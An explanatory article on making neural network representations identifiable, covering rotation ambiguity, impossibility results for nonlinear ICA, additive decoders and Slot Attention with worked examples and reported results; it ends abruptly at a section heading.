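# Building causal variables, objects and agent models into neural networks to make their representations identifiable

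## Why data alone do not fix a network's internal variables

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing many internal values. These values are the network's representation of the input. People who want to understand or steer a network often look for the part of the representation that tracks something they care about, such as where a ball is, how bright a room is, or what another player is trying to do. In general, training does not determine what the internal values stand for, although this search assumes that it does. Many different sets of internal variables account for the same data equally well, and a network may end up with any of them.

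One response is to try to explain what networks compute after they are trained. Another is to build networks whose internal workings are easier to understand from the start. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) argue for the second approach because explanations made after training may not match what the model computes. They add that using such explanations to certify a model's behaviour is even harder when models with quite different internal mechanisms produce identical output. Researchers have tried building causal variables, separate objects and models of other agents into networks.

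In a picture of two balls on a table, the observed data are pixels, which are determined by four numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of each ball. These numbers are latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that the modeller assumes give rise to the data. The generator is the true, unknown function that turns the four positions into pixels. A network designed to recover the positions usually has an encoder, which maps an image to latent variables, and a decoder, which maps latent variables back to an image. Training adjusts both until the decoder's images match the originals. A designer may reserve a block of latent variables, called a slot, for one object. In this example, each ball's slot would hold two numbers.

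An intervention is a change made from outside the system, such as moving a ball by hand rather than watching it roll. A causal variable is one that an intervention can change and that helps determine other variables. If a person controls one of the balls, the network might also contain an agent model, a part that explains the person's behaviour by their goals, beliefs and way of choosing.

Latent variables are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them except for a named set of harmless changes, such as numbering two balls in the other order or measuring in inches. The remaining ambiguity is the set of changes that the data and assumptions still allow. A representation is disentangled if each learned variable, or block of variables, depends on only one true variable or block.

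### Two decoders, one set of images

The basic argument takes a few lines of algebra, and Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, set it out compactly. Suppose each image x arises as x = f(z), where z is the list of true latent variables and f is the generator. Take any invertible function v that turns one list of latent values into another. Define new latent variables ẑ = v⁻¹(z) and a new decoder f∘v, which applies v first and f second. Feeding the new variables to the new decoder gives

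f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z) = x.

The two models' outputs match on every pixel of every image. But v can be arbitrarily complicated, so ẑ may have no interpretable relation to z.

A natural reply is that v will usually change how the latent variables are distributed, so that a modeller who knows the right distribution could rule the impostor out. Sometimes this works. It fails for the distribution that modellers most often choose. Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), and let them set the brightness and the width of a rectangle. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

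a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The covariance of a and b is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly Gaussian variables means that they are independent. So a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first undoes the rotation, with z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2, draws exactly the same rectangles with the same frequencies. But raising a by one unit now raises brightness and width by 0.71 each, and no single variable in this second network represents brightness alone.

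Statisticians have known about this rotation problem for decades from factor analysis, the linear predecessor of these models. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that many deep generative models have the same problem because they assume Gaussian latent variables. These include variational autoencoders, which are encoder–decoder networks that fit a probability distribution over the latent variables.

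Their review also gives an example of why collecting more data does not solve the problem. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and displays heads if the number is zero or more and tails otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. With enough tosses, an observer can estimate this ratio as precisely as they wish, but μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 10, σ = 20 will always fit the results equally well. More tosses reduce the error from having a small sample, but they cannot distinguish between parameter values that give the same chance of heads. More images cannot distinguish between the two rectangle models either, because any given image has the same probability under both.

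### What the impossibility results assume

One way to avoid the rotation problem is to assume that the latent variables are not Gaussian. If they are also independent, and the generator is linear, rotating a pair of them makes the pair dependent, which the analyst can detect. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to unmix signals and recover the original sources up to order and scale. But neural networks are useful because they are nonlinear, and without linearity these assumptions are not enough. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the space of mixing functions is not limited.

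Different sets of independent latent variables can reproduce the same data, as a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s shows. If we observe people's height and weight, we can keep height as it is and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the new variable is independent of height. Height and weight-percentile are therefore independent latent variables that reproduce the data exactly, even if the true causes were diet and genes, each of which affects both measurements. We could also start from any smooth blend of height and weight and construct a second variable independent of it. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a further adjustment can give the two variables any individual distributions, so knowing the distributions of the true causes would not identify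 them either.

The result holds only if the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. The observations must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, with no order in time and no accompanying information about the conditions under which each arose.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version aimed at neural networks. They assume two or more latent variables that are statistically independent and have a probability density. Under these assumptions, an infinite family of invertible functions leaves the joint distribution of the latents unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The 45-degree rotation suggests how to build such a function for variables that are not Gaussian, by stretching each variable until it is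 Gaussian, rotating, and reversing the stretching. A method that uses only x cannot distinguish the original latents from the scrambled ones, so its representation is entangled with at least one of the two sets. The proof covers only independent latents, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

A theorem about arbitrary generators does not rule out success on real images, which might have some structure that the usual methods exploit without anyone having planned it. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets whose true latent variables were known. They covered six methods that were then prominent, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and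 the random starting point accounted for the rest. Good settings also transferred poorly. Settings that had scored best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another in about 59% of trials, and in about 55% when the scoring metric also changed. Some of the models were good, but the team found no way to identify them without access to the true latent variables.

That is strong evidence against the training objectives used at the time, but weaker evidence about architecture, because the study deliberately gave every method the same network design. It did not test whether a different design would have done better.

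### Shrinking the ambiguity

Some ambiguity always remains, so it is more useful to ask how much. To keep the counting simple, we consider only linear changes to the four coordinates of the two balls, where each learned variable is a weighted sum of the true coordinates. The weights form a four-by-four matrix.

| Changes still allowed | Free parameters | Also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | 16 | – |
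| Mixing within each ball's pair of coordinates, none between the pairs | 8 | Swapping the two pairs |
| Rescaling each coordinate separately | 4 | Reordering the coordinates |

With 16 free parameters, every learned variable may blend both balls. With 8, each pair of learned variables describes one ball, though perhaps along tilted axes. With 4, each learned variable is one true coordinate in unfamiliar units. The table only illustrates sizes, and nonlinear changes have no finite parameter count. Building "two slots of two numbers" into a network does not by itself reduce the 16 parameters to 8, because an ordinary decoder can read both slots at once and treat them as four unlabelled numbers. Someone still has to show that a particular constraint excludes the unwanted changes.

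Lachapelle and colleagues group the ways to do this into two kinds. The modeller can restrict the decoder so that f∘v falls outside the permitted class for most v, as their own paper does by requiring the image to be a sum of separately drawn parts. Or the modeller can add structure to the latent variables or the data, so that most v produce latents that break a known pattern.

A restriction on the decoder must be tight enough to exclude spurious solutions but loose enough to allow the process that generated the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example that is too tight, which requires small steps in different latent variables always to produce changes in the observation that are equal in size and at right angles to each other. When there are as many observed variables as latent ones, this forces the decoder to be linear up to a constant shift, so it excludes every nonlinear generator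 along with the spurious solutions. Looser conditions, such as requiring the decoder to be piecewise linear or each latent variable to affect only a few observed ones, allow a wider range of decoders.

The other route needs richer data, or at least more knowledge about how the data arose. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) gave what they describe as the first rigorous and general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA, using time series whose statistics change from one stretch to the next. The latent variables must be independent within every stretch, and the decoder must be the same across stretches. A transformation that mixes the variables but preserves their independence in one stretch will generally break it in another. With enough stretches that differ enough, the only remaining ambiguity is a change to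 each variable separately. Any observed label that shifts the distributions, such as the country a record comes from, can replace the stretch of time. Interventions on the latent variables can have a similar effect.

A proof about language models carries out the reduction from the first row of the table to the last, using some of each route. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and study the difference between the model's internal values for the two. They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly, so reconstructing the differences recovers the concept changes up to an invertible matrix, which has 16 free parameters for four concepts. They then require the recovered changes to be sparse, with as few concepts as possible changing in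 each pair. Any matrix that blends concepts makes the changes less sparse on average, so only reordering and rescaling remain. This result requires that, for any two concepts, each sometimes changes while the other stays fixed. If formality and politeness always change together, the method cannot separate them.

### Scoring recovery

To test whether a network has recovered the true latent variables, researchers train it on synthetic data for which they know those variables, then compare them with the learned ones. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient. To calculate it, they take the absolute correlation between every learned variable and every true one, pair the variables one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. A score of 1 means that each learned variable is a rescaled copy of its partner. A variant based on rank order is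 also unaffected by uneven stretching, as long as larger values stay larger. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the mean correlation coefficient to measure recovery of individual variables.

Middling scores are easy to misread. In the rectangle example, all four correlations have a magnitude of 0.71, so a representation that mixes brightness and width as evenly as possible scores 0.71, although a newcomer might expect a score near zero.

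A high score can also be misleading. Suppose the learned variables are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with equal variance, the score is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same encoder scores 0.99, because each true variable now closely predicts the other. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for linear mixtures in general, and *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) raises the same objection for latent variables that cause one another. This is a problem for research on causal variables, because they are usually correlated.

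Joshi and Saulus's team found other failures by scoring encoders they had constructed by hand, which ruled out bad training as the cause. An encoder that kept a single true variable and dropped the rest still scored 1.0, since the score is computed only from matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. The team recommends reporting the score of a random encoder next to the real one. A common alternative, R², measures how well a linear formula predicts the true variables from the learned ones. Noise inflates R² much less, but any invertible linear blend of the true variables gets a perfect score, so R² cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

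### The argument for built-in structure

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for building in objects and agents in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, a research roadmap that also proposes aligning AI systems by having them infer other agents' preferences. A system that learns the causes behind its observations has to choose among possible networks of cause and effect, and the number of these grows very quickly with the number of variables. Four variables allow 543 networks without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. They argue that evolution has spared animals most of this search. Human infants start with core knowledge, a set of expectations about objects, places, agents, numbers and a few other things that hold in any natural environment. One such expectation is that "objects cannot interact at a distance but agents can". A learner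 that has it does not need to discover that the world contains objects and agents, and can rule out every explanation in which a cup moves because another cup across the room did.

Da Costa and colleagues cite game-playing systems that search for small programs to explain the game. Versions with core knowledge followed more human-like learning trajectories than versions without it. This is evidence about how a system learns, but it provides little evidence about whether the system's internal variables are the true ones. Da Costa and colleagues themselves observe that several causal structures may fit equally well even with unlimited data, and they advise considering more than one. Narrowing the set of candidates can still leave several that fit equally well.

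The case for built-in structure thus needs three separate things to be true, and success with one does not carry over to the next.

The constraint has to rule out some solutions. Whether it does is a mathematical question, because a constraint can look strict and exclude nothing, as the two unlabelled slots above show.

Assumptions that narrow the set of possible solutions must leave the right one in it. Requiring a linear decoder leaves few solutions, but none of them recovers a ball's position, because no pixel brightens in proportion to that position. Locatello and colleagues make the same point when they ask for assumptions about the data set as well as the model. Assumptions taken from core knowledge can also rule out the right solution. Da Costa and colleagues write that if two things seem to interact at a distance, at least one is certainly an agent. Two magnets are a counterexample,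 and a network that treated the rule as certain would have to assign goals to one of them.

Finally, people have to be able to interpret the solution. Da Costa and colleagues list interpretability as a requirement separate from expressiveness and tractability, and an electrical example from Joshi and Saulus's team shows why. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage describe a simple circuit, but temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage. A network that keeps only temperature and current therefore loses no information, yet an engineer who wants to know the voltage has to work it out from those two variables.

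## Additive decoders: separating two balls in an image

If two balls sit apart on a black background, the picture of both is the picture of the first plus the picture of the second, pixel by pixel. Lachapelle and colleagues build this fact into the network. They divide the latent variables into blocks, give each block its own decoder, and add up the images that these decoders produce:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂),

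where z₁ is the block for one ball and z₂ the block for the other. They call such a decoder additive. The encoder is still an ordinary network that takes in the whole image, and the training objective is still to reproduce that image. Nobody labels the balls.

In an additive decoder, unlike an ordinary one, neither block can change what the other adds to the image. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this constraint separates the balls if the true generator is also additive and is nonlinear in enough different ways.

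### From a sum to separate variables

The proof is easiest to follow when the balls move only up and down, so that z₁ and z₂ are single numbers, the two heights. Call the trained network's latent variables a and b, and its decoder f̂₁(a) + f̂₂(b). If the network reconstructs every training image perfectly, its decoder equals f∘v, where the invertible function v converts a and b into the true heights v₁(a, b) and v₂(a, b). Written out, this is

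f₁(v₁(a, b)) + f₂(v₂(a, b)) = f̂₁(a) + f̂₂(b).

So far, each true height may still depend on both a and b. Now differentiate both sides with respect to a, and then with respect to b. The right-hand side becomes zero, since f̂₁(a) does not change with b and f̂₂(b) does not change with a. On the left, the chain and product rules give four terms:

f₁′ · ∂²v₁/∂a∂b + f₁″ · (∂v₁/∂a)(∂v₁/∂b) + f₂′ · ∂²v₂/∂a∂b + f₂″ · (∂v₂/∂a)(∂v₂/∂b) = 0.

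Here f₁′ is a kind of image that gives the rate at which each pixel changes as ball 1 rises. The second derivative f₁″ gives the rate at which f₁′ changes, and f₂′ and f₂″ are the same quantities for ball 2. The equation multiplies each of these four images by a number that is the same for every pixel, and the results add up to zero at every pixel.

Lachapelle and colleagues call the generator sufficiently nonlinear if none of these images is a weighted sum of the others. In matrix terms, the four images are the columns of a matrix W(z), with one row per pixel value, and W(z) must have full column rank at every z in the training range. The weighted sum can then be zero only if all four weights are zero. Two of them settle the matter:

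(∂v₁/∂a)(∂v₁/∂b) = 0 and (∂v₂/∂a)(∂v₂/∂b) = 0.

So the height of each ball depends on a or on b, but not on both. The two heights cannot both depend on the same variable, because the other variable would then affect nothing and v would not be invertible. Each learned variable therefore tracks a different ball.

If the balls also move sideways, W(z) has ten columns: two first derivatives and three second derivatives for each ball. One of each ball's second derivatives is mixed and describes how the effect of moving the ball sideways changes with its height. The proof needs this column because the products above show only that each true coordinate depends on a single learned block. One block might still hold both horizontal positions and the other both vertical ones. The weight on the mixed derivative would then be nonzero, which the rank condition rules out.

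The proof requires almost no assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables. They must vary continuously, but they may depend on each other, and one may cause the other. The impossibility results for independent latents do not apply because most of the generators those results allow are not additive.

### When the rank condition holds

Lachapelle and colleagues give a small example with two latent variables and four outputs. Writing s for z₂ + 1, the generator is

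f(z) = (z₁, z₁², z₁³, z₁⁴) + (s, s², s³, s⁴),

with z₁ between −1 and 0 and z₂ between 0 and 1. The four columns of W(z) are

- f₁′ = (1, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₁³)
- f₁″ = (0, 2, 6z₁, 12z₁²)
- f₂′ = (1, 2s, 3s², 4s³)
- f₂″ = (0, 2, 6s, 12s²).

They check numerically that these columns are independent, but a short argument also shows why. The columns of a square matrix are independent exactly when its rows are. Suppose that some weighted sum of the rows, with weights c₁ to c₄, is zero. Its four entries are the value and slope at z₁, and the value and slope at s, of the cubic

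P(t) = c₁ + 2c₂t + 3c₃t² + 4c₄t³.

The values and slopes of a cubic at two distinct points determine it. The two points here are distinct because z₁ is at most 0 and s is at least 1. Both values and both slopes are zero, so P is zero everywhere and every weight is zero.

The choice of ranges matters because if z₁ and s could be equal, the columns would coincide in pairs at that point and the rank condition would fail. And if the two ranges were the same, swapping the values of z₁ and s would leave the output unchanged, so nobody could tell from the output which value belonged to which variable.

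A linear generator fails the condition everywhere. Let f(z) = z₁p + z₂q, where p and q are two fixed images. Both second derivatives are zero, so two columns of W(z) are zero. Substituting z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b gives a(p + q) + b(p − q), which is still the sum of one image that depends on a and another that depends on b. Any invertible linear change of variables preserves this additive form, so additivity does not identify z₁ and z₂.

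Some curvature is not always enough either. The generator (z₁, z₂, z₁² + z₂²) is curved and additive. Rotating its latent variables by 45 degrees gives new variables a and b. The last output becomes a² + b² and the other two stay linear, so the rotated decoder is also additive. It stays additive because both original variables curve the output in the same direction.

Images of balls are much more favourable. The balls mostly change different pixels, and a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values for at most ten columns. To check that the columns are independent, Lachapelle and colleagues wrote a renderer for two smooth balls that move up and down. They rescaled the four columns to unit length and computed the volume they span, which is 0 if the columns are dependent and 1 if they are all at right angles. The smallest volume over the whole range was about 0.97, but they ran this check on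 purpose-built images, not on the ones they later used for training.

### From each point to the whole range

The argument so far shows only that, near any given image, a small change in *a* moves just one ball. The variables could still be mixed in two ways over the whole range.

One problem is that the learned variable a could track ball 1 in some images and ball 2 in others. If the training range consists of two separate regions, v can leave the variables in place in the first region and swap them in the second, and its derivatives will not reveal the swap. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the range to be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within it joins any two points. The derivatives of v change continuously along such a path, so the matching could switch only by passing through a point where v is not invertible, and there is no such point.

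The other problem can arise even in a connected range. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a range with two legs that join at the top. The second true variable is ((b + 1)² + 1)/2 on one leg and eᵇ on the other, and the two formulas merge smoothly at the join. A small change in a alone never affects this variable. But at b = −0.5, the variable is 0.625 on one leg and about 0.607 on the other, so it still depends on a, because the legs have different values of a.

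To exclude such cases, they also require each block's decoder to be injective, which means that different positions of a ball always give different pictures of it. Integrating the derivatives along a path shows that each learned decoder draws the same picture as one true decoder, up to a fixed image:

f̂₂(b) = f₂(v₂(a, b)) + constant,

if b is the variable that tracks ball 2. The left-hand side does not depend on a, so f₂ must give the same picture at 0.625 as at 0.607. An injective f₂ cannot do this.

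The fixed images add up to zero across the blocks, so one decoder may add a patch of brightness that the other subtracts. Lachapelle and colleagues saw such patches when they displayed each trained decoder's output separately, but not in the sum of the outputs.

### Ten runs with each decoder

Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive and ordinary decoders on 64×64 images of two balls, training each model from ten random initializations. Both models had the same kind of encoder, but the additive one used a full copy of the ordinary decoder for each ball, so it had about twice as many decoder parameters. In the first of three data sets, the balls moved only vertically. In the other two, they moved in both directions, and the researchers discarded every image in which one ball hid part of the other.

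The latent matching score measures separation, with a maximum of 100. For single heights, it is the mean correlation coefficient computed with rank correlations. For two-coordinate blocks, a regression tree predicts each ball's position from one learned block, and R² replaces the correlation. An ordinary decoder has no blocks, so the researchers tried every way to split its four variables into pairs and reported the best score.

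| Data | Additive: score | Ordinary: score | Additive: reconstruction error | Ordinary: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 70.6 ± 5.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Two coordinates, independent balls | 92.2 ± 4.9 | 53.9 ± 7.6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Two coordinates, dependent balls | 99.9 ± 0.02 | 78.1 ± 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images well, so reconstruction error is almost useless for telling which network separated the balls.

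The ordinary decoder separates the balls less well than its scores suggest. Its 70.6 is no better than the score for the evenly mixed brightness and width, which were not separated at all. Its 78.1 on the dependent data is also misleading, because the position of ball 1 in that data determines whether ball 2 is in the top-left or the bottom-right quadrant. The quadrant accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variance in ball 2's coordinates, so even a block that describes only ball 1 predicts ball 2 quite well.

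Most runs of the additive decoder were nearly perfect, but a few with bad starting points pulled the averages down. In the worst run with independent balls, the network drew only one of the two balls. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only networks that reconstruct the images exactly, but it shows that the additive constraint cannot guarantee that training will find such a network.

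Lachapelle and colleagues also tested the need for a connected range by keeping the second ball out of the middle half of its track. The additive decoder's score fell to 69.5, but this drop overstates the loss of separation. In the run with the median score, each learned variable still corresponded to one ball. The second variable no longer rose or fell steadily with its ball's height, which lowers the rank correlation used as the score.

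### Combinations missing from the training data

In the heights-only data, either ball could be in the upper half of a training image, but never both at once. On a graph of one height against the other, the training range is L-shaped, a square with its top-right quarter missing.

An additive decoder should be able to fill in the missing quarter. Each learned decoder matches a true one at every height where its ball appeared in training, regardless of the other ball's height. The sum therefore matches for every combination of those heights, including combinations that never occurred in training. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, after the mathematical term for the set of all combinations. It does not extend to a height that neither ball reached in training.

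In the missing quarter, the additive model scored 89.5 and the ordinary model 73.7, with reconstruction errors of 0.11 and 0.18 respectively. In a typical run, only the additive decoder could draw both balls high. The additive model's error in this quarter was still nearly twice its error on combinations in the training data.

Part of the reason may be the encoder. Lachapelle and colleagues point out in a later summary that their guarantee covers the images the decoder produces from new combinations of latent values, but not whether the encoder finds the right values from a new image. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) showed that this gap matters. Its added training step shuffles latent blocks from two images into a new combination, decodes it, and encodes the result. A penalty trains the encoder to recover the blocks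 that were decoded.

They tested this step on images of two simple shapes, using Slot Attention, a widely used model that represents each object in a slot. The scores below are R² values on combinations not seen in training, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| Model | Recovery of each object's latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
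| Re-encoding penalty | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fixed instead of random starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On familiar combinations, all four versions scored 0.99 on both measures. Making the decoder additive barely helped the complete model unless the encoder was also trained on new combinations. The theory of Wiedemer and colleagues requires both an additive decoder and this encoder training.

Some new combinations could never occur. If the training images include ball 1 to the left of ball 2 and also the reverse, with both at the same height, then the set of all combinations includes both balls in the same place, and the decoder will draw that scene.

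### What the constraint leaves out

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the representation separates one ball from the other, not that it recovers each ball's coordinates. This is the ambiguity in the middle row of the earlier table, but with nonlinear changes also allowed, so a ball's position might be represented as its distance and angle from a corner of the image.

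Smaller blocks would leave less ambiguity, but they would also restrict which images the decoder can produce. Suppose each of the four coordinates had its own block, so a ball's picture was a function of its horizontal position plus a function of its vertical position. Suppose also that a pixel should have brightness 1 when both coordinates match it and 0 when only one does. Because the two functions are added, its brightness when neither matches must be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is impossible. At the other extreme, a single block of four variables allows any decoder and identifies nothing. Lachapelle and colleagues call this the trade-off between identifiability and expressivity. One block per ball works because it fits how the images were generated, but the designer has to know that in advance and supply the correct number of latent variables. The number of objects must also be the same in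 every image. Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn the division into blocks.

The division is harder to choose when the variables of interest are not separate objects. Colour and shape, for example, affect the same pixels, and their effects do not simply add. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that an additive decoder alone failed to separate attributes, objects, or both together. Adding Slot Attention to the encoder gave reasonable results for objects but still failed on the combined task. Sometimes a known transformation can make the effects additive. If brightness multiplies a pattern of positive pixel values, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the theorem applies to the transformed images.

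If the two balls look the same, swapping their positions leaves the image unchanged, so the image no longer determines the latent variables. This breaks another assumption, that the generator is one-to-one. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) relaxes it by requiring the generator to be one-to-one only near each point, with further conditions on the range and the learned decoder. The paper also uses a slightly weaker form of sufficient nonlinearity. It defines disentanglement through the decoder because a continuous encoder may not exist for such images.

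Occlusion is the most serious limit for ordinary photographs. If ball 1 stays still while ball 2 moves in front of it, the latent variables for ball 1 do not change. Its decoder therefore still draws the whole ball, and the pixels where ball 1 is hidden get the sum of both balls' colours. Matthes and colleagues note that additivity generally excludes shadows and reflections as well. It allows semi-transparent objects only if they do not bend light and their colours add exactly.

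Most object-based models handle occlusion with masks, which divide each pixel among the slots in shares that sum to one. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) groups these models with additive decoders, since both assemble an image from separate contributions. But the theorem does not apply to masked models, because its proof requires the second derivatives across blocks to be zero. With masks they are not zero, since increasing one slot's share reduces the others' and each slot's contribution therefore depends on all the slots.

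## Slot models: when each slot must hold one object

Models that divide pixels among slots with masks often separate objects well, even though the theorem about additive decoders does not cover them. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best known of these models, Slot Attention. In practice, it avoids two restrictions of the additive decoder. The number of objects can vary from image to image, because spare slots can draw background instead of objects, and several objects can look identical, because the slots have no fixed order.

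### From image features to slots

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small region and its position. Slot Attention summarises these vectors in a few slots. Every slot starts as a random sample from the same Gaussian, and the module updates all the slots together, usually for three rounds.

Each round begins by scoring how well every slot matches every region. The score is a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the region's features and the other from the slot's current value. A softmax then converts the scores into shares. If Mₙₖ is the score of slot k at region n, and there are K slots, the slot's share of that region is

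Aₙₖ = exp(Mₙₖ) / (exp(Mₙ₁) + … + exp(Mₙ_K)).

Researchers say that slots compete because their shares of each region add up to one. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a region, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first score rises to 4, the second slot's share drops to 0.02, although its own score has not changed.

Next, each slot averages the features of all the regions, with more weight on regions where its share is larger. A small recurrent network then updates the slot by combining this average with its old value. A slot that happens to start with a slightly better match to the red ball therefore gets most of the ball's regions, moves closer to their features, and matches them even better in the next round. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

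The decoder handles each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds the coordinates of each position, and runs a convolutional network that outputs a colour and a mask value for every pixel. A second softmax turns the mask values at each pixel into weights that sum to one, and the pixel's final colour is the weighted average of the slots' colours. The whole system is trained to reproduce the image, without labels.

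Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how closely the masks' grouping of pixels matches the true objects, ignoring the background. Random groupings score 0% and perfect ones 100%. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8%. It scored 98.5% on a greyscale version, so it was not just grouping pixels by colour. It also still worked well on scenes with up to ten objects when the researchers raised the number of slots from seven to eleven.

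These results depend on Slot Attention as well as the decoder. Replacing Slot Attention with an ordinary network that outputs all the slots at once lowered the score on CLEVR6 to 60.4%, and reducing it to a plain version of k-means gave 75.5%. Applying the softmax across regions instead of across slots, which removes the competition between slots, also reduced performance sharply.

### What the architecture guarantees

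Some properties of Slot Attention hold whatever the network learns. The slots' shares of each region sum to one, as do their mask weights at each pixel. All slots pass through the same networks, so starting them in a different order only changes the order of the results. Each slot's colours and raw mask values depend on that slot alone.

None of these properties forces a slot to hold one object. Softmax shares are never zero, so every slot receives some information from every region, and the regions that contribute most to a slot need not belong to the same object. Locatello and colleagues write that "Slot Attention does not know about objects per-se". Whether it groups pixels by object, colour or location depends on the training task. *When Slots Compete* (2026), which proposes a way to merge slots during training, likewise describes the softmax as encouraging slots to specialise.

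Encouraging each slot to hold one object sometimes fails. In one of five runs on images of Tetris-like blocks, the model cut the image into stripes. The researchers could spot this run by its noticeably worse reconstructions, and they left it out of the reported average. Most trained models also spread the background over all the slots. Of five models the researchers trained with eleven slots each, only one gave the background its own slot.

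### Two conditions on how a scene produces pixels

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions that force each slot to hold one object. They believe their paper, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, gives the first identifiability result for slot models. Like the theorem for additive decoders, the result restricts the generator and lets the objects depend on each other statistically, though every combination of latent values must be possible.

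The first condition, compositionality, requires each pixel to depend on at most one slot. A pixel depends on a slot if a small change to the slot's latent variables changes the pixel's value. That slot may differ between images, so the same pixel can belong to ball 1 in one image and ball 2 in another. Compositionality is stricter than additivity. Two overlapping transparent balls whose colours add up satisfy additivity but break compositionality, because the pixels where they overlap depend on both slots.

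Compositionality does not stop a single slot from drawing two objects. The second condition, irreducibility, therefore says that nobody can divide an object's pixels into two independent groups. To state it precisely, take the matrix with one row for each pixel in a group and one column for each latent variable, where each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that variable. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the latent variables can alter the group. An object is irreducible if, for every division of its pixels into groups S₁ and S₂,

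rank(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

Suppose a slot represents a ball by its horizontal and vertical position, and the two groups are the ball's left and right halves. Horizontal and vertical movement change each half in different ways, so each half has rank 2. The whole ball also has rank 2, because only two numbers control it. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the halves share information. If the slot's two numbers were instead the heights of two separate balls, each ball would have rank 1 and the pair rank 2. That equals 1 + 1, so the slot would fail the condition.

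This amounts to a definition of an object, and it is close to the Gestalt psychology principle that people see things that move together as one thing. The definition does not depend on how often things occur together. A coffee cup makes a table more likely to be in the picture, but they are two objects because each can move without the other.

### Counting how much each slot can hold

Brady and colleagues prove that each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true slot if the generator satisfies both conditions, the encoder and decoder invert each other exactly, the decoder is compositional, and the learned slots have as many latent variables as the true ones. As with additive decoders, the coordinates within a slot can still be scrambled.

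The proof compares the rank of an object's pixels with the number of latent variables in a slot. The learned latent variables are an invertible function of the true ones, so every group of pixels has the same rank in the learned decoder as in the true generator. If each slot has two latent variables, the pixels that one slot generates have a rank of at most 2. If different slots generate two groups of pixels, their combined rank is the sum of their separate ranks.

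Suppose, for contradiction, that one learned slot draws pixels from both balls. If it draws all of ball 1, those pixels have rank 2. Adding any pixel of ball 2 raises the rank to at least 3, but the slot can supply only 2. If it draws only part of ball 1, other slots must draw the rest. The ranks of the two parts then add up to 2, the rank of the whole ball, but irreducibility requires a larger sum. Both cases are impossible, so the slot draws pixels from only one ball.

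The slot's latent variables, like its pixels, depend on only one ball. Every variable in the slot affects at least one of its pixels, so if moving ball 2 changed the learned slot for ball 1, some pixel of ball 1 would change too. But moving ball 2 doesn't change those pixels. By a continuity argument like the one for additive decoders, each slot also represents the same ball in every image.

Real scenes break compositionality in several ways. When one ball partly covers another, the pixels along the edge between them depend on both balls. Reflections and translucent objects make larger areas depend on more than one slot. Identical objects are also a problem for this theorem, because it requires an invertible generator.

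### Measuring compositionality

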